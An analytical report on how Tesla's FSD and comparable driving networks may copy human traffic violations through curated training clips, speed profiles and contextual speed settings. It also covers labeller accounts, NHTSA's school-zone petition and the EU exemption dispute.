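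Grading clips has an advantage over grading drivers, because an impatient driver still handles many situations well and a careful one sometimes makes mistakes. But a grader sees only a short recording, and may not be able to tell whether the driver was speeding if the car passed a speed limit sign before the clip began.

Musk's instruction could also let traffic violations into the training data. Uber's star ratings come from passengers, who notice hard braking, sharp turns and hesitation. Few passengers would take away a star because the driver rolled slowly through an empty intersection or drove 5 mph over the limit, and a passenger late for a flight might prefer it. A grader who followed the instruction literally would remove rough driving but keep a lot of smooth, illegal driving.

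### What gets past the graders

Graders who did apply the law would still make mistakes, and these would matter more where bad behaviour is more common. Suppose a grader rejects 90% of bad clips and accepts 90% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 clips are bad, the grader accepts 30 bad clips and 630 good ones, so about 4.5% of the accepted clips are bad. If 995 of the 1,000 are bad, the same grader accepts on average 99.5 bad clips and 4.5 good ones, so about 96% of the accepted clips are bad.

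In general, if a share *b* of the clips is bad, and the grader misses a share *m* of the bad ones and rejects a share *r* of the good ones, the bad share of the accepted clips is

*bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)]

Grading therefore divides the ratio of bad clips to good ones by (1 − *r*)/*m*, whatever the starting ratio. In this example the divisor is 9, so a ratio of 3 to 7 becomes 1 to 21, but a ratio of 199 to 1 falls only to 22 to 1. The table applies the same grader to several violations, at rates that observers have measured or, in the last row, that Tesla has claimed.

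| Violation | Share of clips before grading | Share of accepted clips |
|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, Colorado camera study | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Speeding on 30 mph roads, British traffic counts | 43% | 7.7% |
| No full stop, Barnwal and colleagues, all passages | 62% | 15% |
| No full stop, Barnwal and colleagues, no interference | 79% | 29% |
| No full stop, Tesla's figure | 99.5% | 96% |

This grader is good enough for every violation except the last if the network always takes the most likely action, because the bad clips end up in the minority whenever they make up less than 90% of the original clips. A network that picks actions at random, according to their learned probabilities, would still fail to stop at 15% of signs if it trained on the clips in the third row.

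Several rounds of grading help only if the graders make different mistakes. If 99.5% of clips are bad at the start, three fully independent rounds would leave a set with 21% bad clips, and a fourth would reduce that to 3%. But if one grader misses a rolling stop, perhaps because the car slowed to 1 mph, the next grader is likely to miss it too. The rolling stops that get through are probably the slowest ones, so a network trained on them might roll through signs more slowly than the average driver.

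For some rules, software can do better than human graders. A car records its own speed, so a program that knows where the stop line was can reject every clip without a full stop. Full stops are scarce, so the company still has to weight those clips more heavily or record more of them. To check for speeding, the program also needs the speed limit, and a misread sign would make it accept unlawful clips or reject lawful ones. People still have to judge whether a driver left a cyclist enough room or pulled out too early. Most drivers probably do these things acceptably, so human grading should work fairly well there.

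All of this assumes that the graders agree with the law about which clips are bad. Suppose they reject only 10% of the clips without a full stop, because the car went through too fast, and 30% of the clips with one, because the driver kept passengers waiting. If 62% of the original clips lack a full stop, 68% of the accepted clips will, so the grading would have made the habit more common.

### Golden Manual driving

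When few customers obey a traffic rule, a company can pay people to obey it. Tesla's Golden Manual driving in Europe totaled 1,953,566 miles, not counting the nearly 1 million miles Tesla drove there with FSD engaged to test the system.

About 48% of the Golden Manual miles were on highways, 16% on other major roads, 23% on busier town streets and 13% on local streets. For European owners driving their Teslas by hand in 2025, the shares were 45%, 17%, 27% and 10%. This similarity suggests that Tesla wanted a general sample of good European driving. If it had mainly wanted full stops or other rare manoeuvres, it would probably have driven more of the miles in towns, though operators may have sought out particular intersections on each type of road.

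Tesla's operators drove 201,507 miles in Germany, 182,600 in the United Kingdom and 159,764 in France. Recording in each country also helps keep the training data consistent with local law, because the clips show local signs and priority rules. The British miles are especially useful because the United Kingdom is the only one of the eight countries in Tesla's breakdown where people drive on the left.

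Golden Manual driving is still a very small part of the driving Tesla could train on. European owners of Teslas with active safety features drove about 8.9 billion miles by hand in 2025, or roughly 4,600 miles for each mile that an operator recorded. If Tesla trained on both sources in proportion to their mileage, the operators' driving would have little effect, so Tesla must give it much more weight or use only a small selection of its customers' clips. It may also use few European customer clips, in which case the network would learn European driving largely from professionals.

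A network can recognise European signs and road markings, so it may learn to drive like Tesla's operators when it sees them and like graded American customers elsewhere. The same software would then come closer to a full stop in Munich than in Phoenix. Comparing the car's lowest speed at stop lines in the two cities would test this, if the intersections were similarly busy.

In explaining why FSD does not fit Europe's existing driver-assistance rules, Tesla claimed that obedience to traffic rules emerges from imitating good drivers. It also said that FSD chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", and that this is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". But a regulator can test whether a car stops at the line without knowing how its software decides to stop.

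For a fuller account of the end-to-end approach, Tesla refers regulators to Ashok Elluswamy's talk at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision. It also provides a video of sample training clips. The clips show what Tesla accepted, but to judge the grading, regulators would also need to know what the graders rejected and why. Tesla's idea of high-quality driving evidently includes some speeding, since the company asks permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit when that suits the surrounding traffic.

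### What Tesla's labellers have told reporters

Several workers who labelled Tesla's videos have described instructions that conflict with this picture of careful selection. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former employees who labelled videos for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In a passage of the report quoted by Quartz, seven workers said that Tesla seemed at times to take a relaxed view of traffic rules. Some said they were told to ignore signs that banned U-turns or right turns on red, reportedly so that the car would "drive like a human, not a robot that's just following the rules".

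Futurism describes an essay that an anonymous employee at the Buffalo site dictated to Business Insider. The employee recalled occasional instructions of this kind and said that they made colleagues uncomfortable, but that managers sometimes listened to the workers' concerns. Quartz, InsideEVs and Futurism all relay Business Insider's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

The effect of an instruction to ignore road rules depends on the labellers' task. According to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024), the labellers taught the system to recognise road markings, signs and objects, using footage from Tesla's test drivers and from owners who had opted in. If they left a "No Turn on Red" sign unmarked, the network could learn to overlook such signs, and the violation would look like a recognition error. If they were grading clips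 and accepted one in which a driver turned illegally, the car would copy the habit. In both cases the decision would be closer to an allowance written into the software, because a manager had chosen the outcome, but no line of code or release note would record it.

Some of the instructions may have an innocent explanation. A sign can apply to another lane or only at certain hours, and a supervisor might reasonably tell workers to disregard it in a particular clip. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the reported aim of making the car less like a robot. Workers also handled footage from various countries in a single workflow, so they had to keep track of each region's rules. A tired worker could easily accept a turn on red that was legal in one country but illegal where the car recorded it.

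Over a dozen current and former employees told Business Insider that workers examined clips from Musk's own cars meticulously and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers, such as YouTubers (Electrek, 2024). FSD may therefore handle those drivers' routes better than other roads. This is also curation, but it selects clips by who owns the car rather than how well they drive. It could also mislead the public, because many people judge FSD by those YouTubers' videos.

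Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. The labellers had marked footage from cars using FSD as good or bad driving. Five said that the clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. Their accounts concern which of FSD's own faults Tesla tried to correct, and do not establish how the company grades human drivers. Still, if Tesla seldom corrected speeding in FSD, any speeding habit the network had copied would be more likely to persist.

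Four former employees said that managers often started new projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making a mistake. One project dealt with railway crossings, another with sunlight that blinded the cameras. Choosing projects this way favours faults that look alarming on video. A car that fails to stop at a railway crossing will attract far more attention than one that drives 8 mph over the limit in a line of cars going the same speed.

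In the interviews, five labellers described a hectic workplace with shifting priorities, where monotonous work and generally low pay caused constant turnover. The Utah department doubled to about 300 people in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and worked mainly on that launch. New and hurried graders probably miss more than the 10% of bad clips assumed in the example above. If they missed 20%, grading would reduce the ratio of bad clips to good ones by a factor of only 4.5.

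These accounts are limited evidence. The labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, Reuters did not review the videos, and people who have left a company may be more critical of it than those who stayed. But nine former employees from the same unit are a substantial group, and several described the same problems. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey cited the labellers' criticisms in a letter to Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, to support his objections to Tesla's safety statistics (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The letter adds political pressure but no new evidence about the training.

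### Choosing the driver instead of the clip

Selecting experienced owners, as Li Auto does, is simpler than grading every clip, because the company can score each driver once and then use much of that person's driving. This works well for habits that only some drivers have. Suppose that a fifth of drivers fail to stop fully at 10% of stop signs, and the rest at 75%. Together they fail at 62%, the rate Barnwal and colleagues recorded. A company that used only the careful fifth's driving would reduce the rate to 10%, and grading their clips with the 90% accurate grader would reduce it to about 1%.

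But if every driver failed to stop fully at 62% of stop signs, choosing which drivers to copy would not help. Barnwal and colleagues' data do not show how evenly the missed stops are spread across drivers. They do show that drivers stop fully far more often when a crossing vehicle affects their approach, so even people who drive carefully in traffic may roll through an empty intersection.

Experience is also a poor predictor of whether a driver obeys the law. With long practice, drivers become smoother and better at anticipating others, but they also learn which speed limits the police rarely enforce. To remove particular violations, a company would have to score the owners of its cars on those violations. If it selects only a small group of owners, its network is trained mostly on the roads and weather where those people drive.

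### Copying the cars nearby

A recording car's sensors also capture the vehicles around it, whose drivers no company has selected or trained. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) trains a network to copy those drivers as well. In one example, the recording car waits at a red light while other cars move through the scene. The network learns very little from the waiting car, but a nearby car that turns demonstrates a much rarer manoeuvre. The researchers recalculated the scene from the turning car's position and trained the network to do what its driver did.

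The researchers used PLUTO, an existing system that learns to plan a car's path by imitation, and nuPlan, a public dataset that includes 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. PLUTO receives a detailed map and the positions and speeds of nearby objects instead of camera images, so it is much easier to change the viewpoint from one car to another. From each scene, the researchers kept only vehicles that stayed in view throughout, within 50 metres of the recording car and on the drivable part of the road.

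The next step was to choose among these vehicles by how much they turned. Write *h* for the sum of a vehicle's changes of direction during the clip, with left and right turns both counting as positive. The chance of choosing vehicle *i* is

exp(*h*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ/τ)

where τ, known as the temperature, controls how strongly the method prefers vehicles that turn. Suppose that three cars change direction by 3, 11 and 40 degrees in total, or about 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7 radians. With τ = 0.5, the chances of choosing them are 17%, 22% and 61%. With τ = 0.1 the method chooses the third car 99% of the time, and with an infinite τ it chooses each car equally often.

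The test used the 20 scenes from each of 14 types on which a leading rule-based planner had scored worst. It was closed-loop, meaning each system's actions changed what happened next, although the other cars kept to their recorded paths. Each system received an overall score from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores when the researchers added one nearby vehicle per scene where possible.

| Training scenes | PLUTO alone | Vehicles chosen by turning (τ = 0.5) | Vehicles chosen at random |
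|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 49.6 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 |

The extra vehicles helped most with 10,000 scenes, where the separate collision-avoidance score also rose from 83.9 to above 91. The preference for vehicles that turn mattered only with 1,000 scenes, where choosing at random made the system worse. Sonmez and colleagues also tried adding two vehicles per scene, which raised the score to 65.7 with 1,000 scenes but gave a lower score than adding one with 10,000 scenes. They report a single score for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

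These results suggest that, at least for avoiding collisions, a network can benefit from ordinary drivers whom nobody has graded. A greater variety of manoeuvres seems to have outweighed whatever bad driving came with it. This supports using a large customer fleet. But the gain from choosing vehicles based on their turning was 1.7 points with 1,000 scenes, 10.2 with 10,000 and only 2.6 with 100,000, and Tesla's dataset is far larger than any in this test.

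The study provides much less evidence about traffic violations. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vehicles may have driven unsafely and suggest that future work could filter them out. Their method could even favour unsafe drivers, since a car that swerves between lanes may score as highly as one that follows a bend. The method would seldom select a car that rolls straight through a stop sign, because the car hardly turns, but it would often select one that rolls through while turning right.

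The test would probably not reveal habits the network learned this way. Its separate scores cover collisions, dangerously short gaps, staying on the road, comfort and progress, but not whether the car obeyed signs or speed limits. PLUTO also uses hand-written checks, including one for traffic rules, to choose between the paths its network proposes, so it could reject an illegal path before that path affected the score.

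Other published selection methods also would not separate lawful drivers from those who break the rules. Sonmez and colleagues cite Bronstein and colleagues (2023), who trained a planner on 10% of a dataset, picking scenes that a separate program had rated as difficult. The planner performed as well as one trained on all the data and had significantly fewer collisions. Wayve's researchers balanced their clips by steering angle and speed. All three teams looked for unusual or difficult driving, whether or not it was lawful.

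### Who counts as a good driver

All of these choices depend on a definition of good driving, and the possible definitions often conflict. Obeying the law is the clearest definition, and the car's instruments can largely check whether a driver obeyed the rules on speed and stopping. But it is the one drivers like least. Many Americans consider 10 mph over the limit acceptable, and a car that always keeps to the limit on a fast-moving freeway may annoy its owner and the drivers behind it. Strict obedience can also be impractical, for example when a delivery van blocks a lane and the only way past is over a solid line.

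Musk's Uber comparison implies judging drivers by passenger comfort, which separates smooth driving from rough driving. A gentle rolling stop is more comfortable than a full one, and steady speeding feels much like steady legal driving, so selecting for comfort will not discourage either habit.

Counting interventions has a similar weakness, because supervising drivers seldom correct a car for doing what they would do themselves. Former labellers told Reuters that the Utah office, too, had large screens showing the miles between interventions, and one said the figure rose and fell "like the stock market". Labellers who see that number every day may well start to treat a drive without interventions as a good one.

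Reducing crashes would be the most defensible aim, but crashes are too rare to use for grading clips or drivers. In North America in 2025, people driving Teslas by hand with active safety features had about one major collision per 2 million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average one about every 160 years. Even if reckless drivers crashed three times as often, about 91% of them would go five years without a major collision, compared with 97% of average drivers, so a company that chose drivers by their crash records would screen out few of the reckless ones.

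Companies can instead use events that are more common than crashes. Tesla compares FSD with human drivers on automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration, hard cornering and turn signal use. These events are frequent enough to help identify drivers who follow too closely or react late. But a driver who rolls through empty intersections and drives 8 mph over the limit would still do very well on all four measures if they braked early and signaled every turn.

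A company can also combine the definitions by rejecting clips in which the driver broke the law, then choosing among the rest for comfort. For a stop sign, it could reject every clip in which the car did not stop completely, then prefer those in which the driver braked gently. Engineers can also enforce this order of priorities with reinforcement learning, by penalising violations directly.

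## Speeding with Tesla's system in the United States

Drivers using Tesla's FSD can still influence how fast the car goes, but since October 2025 they have chosen between named driving styles instead of numbers. When the car speeds, the driver may have chosen to, but in most known cases the driver's choice explains only part of the speed.

### What sets the speed

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, lists factors that determine the car's speed, including the selected speed profile, navigation data, "historical data from other Tesla vehicles", the speed of surrounding traffic and the posted limit. Tesla does not give their relative weight. The network also estimates a suitable speed for the road, having learned from how fast people drove in similar scenes.

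Before version 14, the driver set a ceiling and the network chose a speed below it. Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* describes a "speed model" that recommended a speed no faster than the maximum the driver had selected. Write *v*ₙ for the speed the network would choose by itself, *L* for the limit the car has detected and *o* for the driver's speed offset. The car's speed is then

*v* = min(*v*ₙ, *L*(1 + *o*))

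With an offset of 20% above the speed limit, the ceiling on a 45 mph road is 54 mph. If the network's speed is 50 mph, the car drives at 50, and if it is 64, the car drives at 54. The network's speed was often below the ceiling. Not a Tesla App, a website that follows Tesla's software, reported that under version 13, cars on highways stayed far below the speed the driver had selected and often slowed down again after the driver tapped the accelerator.

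Phil Duan, an engineer on Tesla's AI team, called the set speed a legacy of cruise control and argued that the car should work out the right speed itself. Version 14 took a large step in that direction. According to its release notes, which Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) reproduces, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead of the exact maximum speed, and more assertive profiles have higher maximums. The car therefore still has a maximum speed, but Tesla sets it for each profile.

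Speeding can come from any part of this calculation. If people in the clips sped on similar roads, *v*ₙ will be above the limit, and the car has copied a habit. If the car misreads a sign or has an outdated map, *L* is wrong, which is a recognition error. Drivers set the offset and now set the profile, but a ceiling that Tesla places above the limit is also an allowance written into the system. A law mismatch is possible even within one country. A rural two-lane road may have a limit of 70 mph in Texas and 55 mph in New York, so a network that judged by how the road looks could drive too fast in New York.

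The historical data may give the system a second way to copy human drivers. If the data includes how fast people drove their Teslas on the same stretch of road, the car can match local speeds without having learned them in training. If it also includes trips on which FSD set the speed, the software is partly copying its own past speeds.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

The manual describes five profiles:

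| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | At "normal speed", adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit, with the wording "at or below the speed limit" in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for the Model 3. Both copies give Sloth as the default, so a car should keep to the limit if its owner never changes the setting, provided it identifies the limit correctly.

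Standard is harder to classify. A driver who selects it has asked for normal driving, and on many American freeways the normal speed is above the limit. A Tesla in Standard that goes 8 mph over the limit in a line of cars is doing what the manual describes, but its driver never chose a specific speed. Tesla chose to let the car match the traffic, so its speed depends on the drivers around it.

The driver's intention to speed is clearer with the Mad Max profile, which Tesla added in October 2025 with version 14.1. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* warn that the speed FSD selects may differ from the limit and that the driver is responsible for it at all times. Tesla also reposted a description of the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace" while remaining very smooth. NHTSA, which had opened an investigation earlier that month into traffic violations by cars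 using FSD, asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max. Claims Journal quotes the agency's statement that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". The profile was still in the cars in August 2026.

Drivers can select the Mad Max profile, but the car first had to learn to weave through traffic. Tesla does not explain in the manual or the release notes how the network carries out a profile. One common method is to give the network the profile as an extra input. In the 60/40 example, engineers could label the clips of drivers going 5 mph over the limit as "Hurry" and the rest as "Chill". The network would then learn both habits separately, and the driver's selection would determine which one it uses. If Tesla works this way, it has kept the speeding drivers' habit and made it an option in a menu. Engineers could reach a similar result without any clips of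 fast drivers by rewarding speed in reinforcement learning.

Tesla also seems to have used fixed caps. A reviewer for Teslarati found that the Hurry profile in version 14.2.1 would not go more than 10 mph over the limit on freeways and held up traffic, while Mad Max was "sort of over the top". The round number suggests that an engineer chose the cap. The reviewer found that the next release, which refined the profiles, performed much better.

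Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to a first group of American customers on November 21, 2026, and Musk has said a wide release will follow in December. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the update improves speed handling for each profile, in school zones and in bad weather. The profiles remain, and FSD still requires a driver who watches the road.

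Version 15 can also slow down when it detects a speed camera, which matters mainly when the car is speeding. The driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile, and after two cancellations at the same camera the car no longer slows there. Many people brake for cameras and then speed up again, and that habit may have inspired the function, but the two-cancellation rule and the list of saved locations suggest that engineers wrote it.

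### openpilot, where the set speed is only a ceiling

Software without named profiles makes it easier to see how much of a car's speed is copied from human drivers. The American company comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many car models. The company trains its network on recordings of its users' driving and gives it no explicit rules about lanes, intersections or traffic law.

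Openpilot's Chill mode, which is unrelated to Tesla's profile of the same name, works much like ordinary adaptive cruise control. It aims for the speed the driver sets and slows for cars ahead. Experimental mode, which *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced, instead drives at "the speed that the model thinks a human would drive". It slows for turns and stops at traffic lights and stop signs, and the driver's set speed is only an upper bound.

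Suppose a road has a 45 mph limit and people usually drive it at 52 mph. If the driver sets 70 mph and the road is empty, the car will approach 70 in Chill mode but settle at about 52 in Experimental mode. The 25 mph excess in Chill mode is entirely the driver's choice. In Experimental mode the driver has only allowed the car to speed, and the 7 mph excess is a copied habit. If the driver sets 45 mph, the car keeps to the limit in both modes. Comparing the modes on the same road would therefore show how much of the speed is copied. This is much harder to do with a Tesla because the profile may change both the maximum speed and the speed at which the network tends to drive.

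*openpilot 0.11* describes a test that comes close to measuring the network's default speed directly. The developers placed the network on a simulated, empty highway at several starting speeds and let it settle on a speed. With no other car to follow, that speed has to come mostly from what the network learned. Earlier versions did not reliably reach a reasonable highway speed. The new version did better after the team trained it in a simulator that is itself a neural network.

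The same test could show whether the posted limit has any effect. The developers could add a 55 mph sign to the scene, then replace it with a 70 mph sign. A network that had learned to obey signs would settle at a different speed for each, while one that judged only by the look of the road would not.

The company's descriptions explain how openpilot is supposed to choose a speed, but they don't include measurements of how often it exceeds the limit. Users still seem content to let it choose. Those who run its test releases now prefer Experimental mode to cruise control, though people who install test software are not typical drivers.

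### Drivers who blamed the car

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, published body-camera video of an officer stopping a Tesla that was travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The man in the driver's seat told the officer, "I wasn't driving. It was the Tesla autoassist." The officer replied that the car did not have a driver's licence and asked for the man's. The man received a citation, according to CBS News' *"I wasn't driving," police remind Colorado drivers they are responsible*.

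The driver's excuse does not show which system was on. Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph* treats it as FSD, but in TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* the driver names Autopilot, Tesla's older system. With Autopilot, the driver chooses a cruising speed, so 64 mph would be the driver's setting. With FSD, the speed would depend on the profile and the speed limit the car had detected. The car's log would contain both, but the police did not need it because the person in the driver's seat is liable with either system.

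Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, gave a fuller account of his own speeding ticket in Quebec that summer. He turned on FSD in the Standard profile to show it to two passengers. Within two minutes the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and an officer caught it on radar. Lambert wrote in Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* that his video shows FSD active and his foot off the accelerator. The video does not show the profile. He accepted that the ticket was his responsibility.

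Lambert reports that on highways Standard cruises at 111 km/h, 11% above Quebec's usual highway limit of 100. If Standard always allowed 11% over the limit, the car would have driven at about 56 km/h on the 50 km/h road, and if it always allowed 11 km/h over, at 61. It drove at 78, so a fixed allowance is an unlikely explanation if the car had the right limit.

If the car took the limit to be 70 km/h, however, an allowance of 11% would give 77.7 km/h. This may be a coincidence. Lambert writes that other FSD owners have the same trouble on that road, which could be because the map data has the wrong limit there, or because people habitually drive fast there and the car copies them. Knowing what limit the screen showed would help to decide between these explanations, but Lambert does not report it.

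Lambert blames Tesla for removing the speed offset. He argues that he would have set it to 15 km/h, which would have kept the car at about 65. That is true only if the car was using the correct limit of 50. If it was using a limit of 70, his offset would have allowed 85 km/h and he would have received the same ticket. A fixed maximum speed like openpilot's would have worked in either case, but the driver must lower it by hand after leaving a faster road.

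VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11701831* records a Texas owner's claim that version 14 routinely exceeds limits by 5 to 20 mph, relies on inaccurate map data and follows traffic even in school zones. The complaint is weak evidence because nobody has verified it and the owner describes version 13.2.9 as "my current" software, so the owner may be repeating what other drivers reported. The owner also claims that the driver can correct the speed only by turning FSD off, which is doubtful because the scroll wheel still selects a slower profile.

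Owners have asked Tesla to restore a maximum speed setting. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy refused on August 3, 2026, calling such a control "an anti pattern", an engineer's term for a common solution that makes things worse. Teslarati (2026) quotes him as saying that Tesla was instead working on learning users' "implied preferences". If that means learning from when an owner presses the accelerator or changes the profile, the car will copy one person instead of a fleet. If an owner regularly speeds it up on a 30 mph street, the car could start speeding there unprompted. Version 15's rule for speed cameras already works in a similar way, since two cancellations change what the car does on later drives.

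The driver is liable in all of these cases because FSD requires supervision. Tesla's manual states, "You are driving Model S at all times," and the Parker police told drivers that this applies to every system from adaptive cruise control to FSD. The rule is reasonable because a driver who sees the speedometer at 64 in a 45 mph zone can brake.

But the rule depends on drivers paying attention, and version 15 makes Tesla's attention monitoring less strict in the faster profiles. A driver using Mad Max, whose car is the most likely to be speeding, will therefore get fewer reminders to watch the road but will still be liable for the speed.

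### Robotaxis and school zones

Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to choose a profile or watch the speedometer. Videos from the service's first days in Austin, in June 2025, showed cars exceeding the posted limit, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. NHTSA contacted Tesla about the videos. Profit by Pakistan Today's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025) reports that Tesla asked the agency to keep confidential the company's answers to earlier safety questions about the service.

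On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, where a lower limit applies while children arrive or leave. The agency opened a file, DP26010, on October 9 and published documents about it three days later. The petition asks for a formal investigation of 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles that drive with Tesla's automated system on. The Cybercab is a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals.

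The petitioner supplied links to three videos on social media. The agency's summary lists four incidents, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* divides these into one complaint to NHTSA and three reports from social media. The three reports may describe the same events as the videos, in which case the petition is based on four events in all. A video could show that a car was speeding if it showed the speed, the sign and whether the zone was active, but it could not show why.

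NHTSA estimates Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, but according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), independent counts up to June had found only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Part of the difference may come from the Cybercab, which Tesla added to the Austin service in September. The agency's figure may also include cars that Tesla has certified with the Texas authorities but does not use every day. Four incidents would be a much higher rate for a few dozen cars than for 1,000, and neither figure shows how many active school zones the cars passed through.

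NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition, until January 21, 2027, to grant or deny it. If the agency grants it, it will begin a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) stresses that opening the file does not imply that Tesla broke any rule. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

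If the allegation is true, a driver setting cannot be the cause, because Tesla decides how assertively its robotaxis drive. If Tesla let them match the speed of traffic, as the Standard setting does, and the traffic near a school was speeding, the violation would be partly due to an allowance Tesla wrote into the system. Who makes that choice will soon matter for ordinary owners too. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Elluswamy told investors in October that the first customers' cars could join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027.

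A recognition error is also plausible, because school-zone limits are unusually hard to read. The car must detect the sign and then use a flashing light or the printed hours to work out whether the lower limit applies. If a zone is active for three hours a day on 180 days a year, the lower limit applies for 540 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 6%. Those hours would make up a larger share of clips because traffic is heavier then, but most clips from school zones would still show people driving lawfully at the ordinary speed. A network could match the driving in nearly all of these clips while ignoring the flashing light. Nebot and Berrio Perez reported the opposite mistake, in which FSD kept to a lower limit outside its hours. Errors in both directions would suggest that the system has trouble telling when a conditional limit applies.

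People also speed past schools, so the cars may have copied them. Evidence for this would be a car that detected the active school zone correctly and still matched the speed of the human drivers around it. Tesla's logs should contain the detected limit, the state of the flashing light and the speed of nearby cars, and NHTSA could ask for them in a formal investigation. Tesla promised "more natural speed handling in school zones" for customers' cars with version 15. If "natural" means closer to how people drive, the change could as easily make the cars drive faster near schools as slower.

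## Europe's dispute over following traffic above the limit

Unlike NHTSA, European authorities must approve a driver-assistance system before drivers can use it, so Tesla had to apply for permission to let its cars exceed the speed limit they detect. EU governments have disagreed about the application since April 2026. The application has also led Tesla to give more detailed reasons for speeding than it has in the United States.

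### Approval by exemption

The main European rules for systems like FSD are in UN Regulation 171. It covers systems that control both steering and speed while the human is still legally the driver, according to the *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels. Under existing law, a car may steer itself if the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and some systems let the driver take them off on motorways. FSD goes further by driving through towns without the driver's hands on the wheel and starting manoeuvres by itself.

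Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, allows exemptions from such rules for new technology. One country's vehicle authority can provisionally approve a system if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe and as good for the environment as the existing rules require. Other countries may then recognise that approval. For the approval to apply across the EU, the European Commission must authorise it after a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles (TCMV), where each member state has a representative.

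Tesla requested five exemptions from Regulation 171. Two let the car start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. A third lets the car start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention, and a fourth permits stronger sideways acceleration. The fifth lets the car adjust its maximum speed to surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

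The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, granted provisional approval to Tesla's FSD Supervised on April 10, 2026, after 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between recent Teslas without FSD and test cars driving with it in Europe, and more than 1,000 test runs by the RDW itself. According to Antena 3's *Sistemul Tesla care permite mașinilor să vireze, să frâneze și să accelereze*, eleven other countries had approved the system by November 25: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

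The committee's decision will also affect other carmakers. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, if the Commission authorises FSD, Article 40 of the same law obliges it to start adapting the rules to the new technology. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, expects the process to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use what Tesla had obtained as an exception. ETSC objects that the committee decides behind closed doors and that outside groups have no formal opportunity to comment.

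### Two ways to exceed the limit

The system the Dutch approved could exceed the detected limit in two ways. The first is the speed offset, which the driver selects. Until November 2026, it went up to 50% above the detected limit, so a driver on a 50 km/h road could raise the maximum speed to 75 km/h. As in the United States before version 14, the offset set only a maximum. According to Traficom, the system could not exceed 120 km/h on motorways, the highest limit in Finland.

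The second is contextual speed, which Tesla sells as "Contextual Max Speed" and calls "vision max speed" in its dossier. The software raises the maximum speed by itself based on what the cameras see around the car, which can include the speed of other vehicles. Europe does not have the American range of profiles from Sloth to Mad Max, according to Reuters (*Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, TimesLIVE, 2026), so these two functions largely determine how far above the limit a European Tesla may go.

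The driver sets the offset. With contextual speed, engineers have allowed the car to exceed the limit it has detected, by an amount that depends on the people driving nearby. This is therefore another way to copy human speeding, and curating the training video cannot correct it, because no company chooses which drivers surround the car.

The conditions for contextual speed are less clear. Traficom says the car adapts to other traffic if the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate, and the Czech transport ministry described the condition as low confidence in the recognised limit. In its exemption request, Tesla says only that the function applies "in certain cases" and that the aim is to drive at an appropriate speed for the traffic. Under the narrower condition, the function would mostly help a car that had not reliably detected the limit. Under Tesla's wording, a car that had read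 the sign correctly could also exceed the limit when the surrounding cars did.

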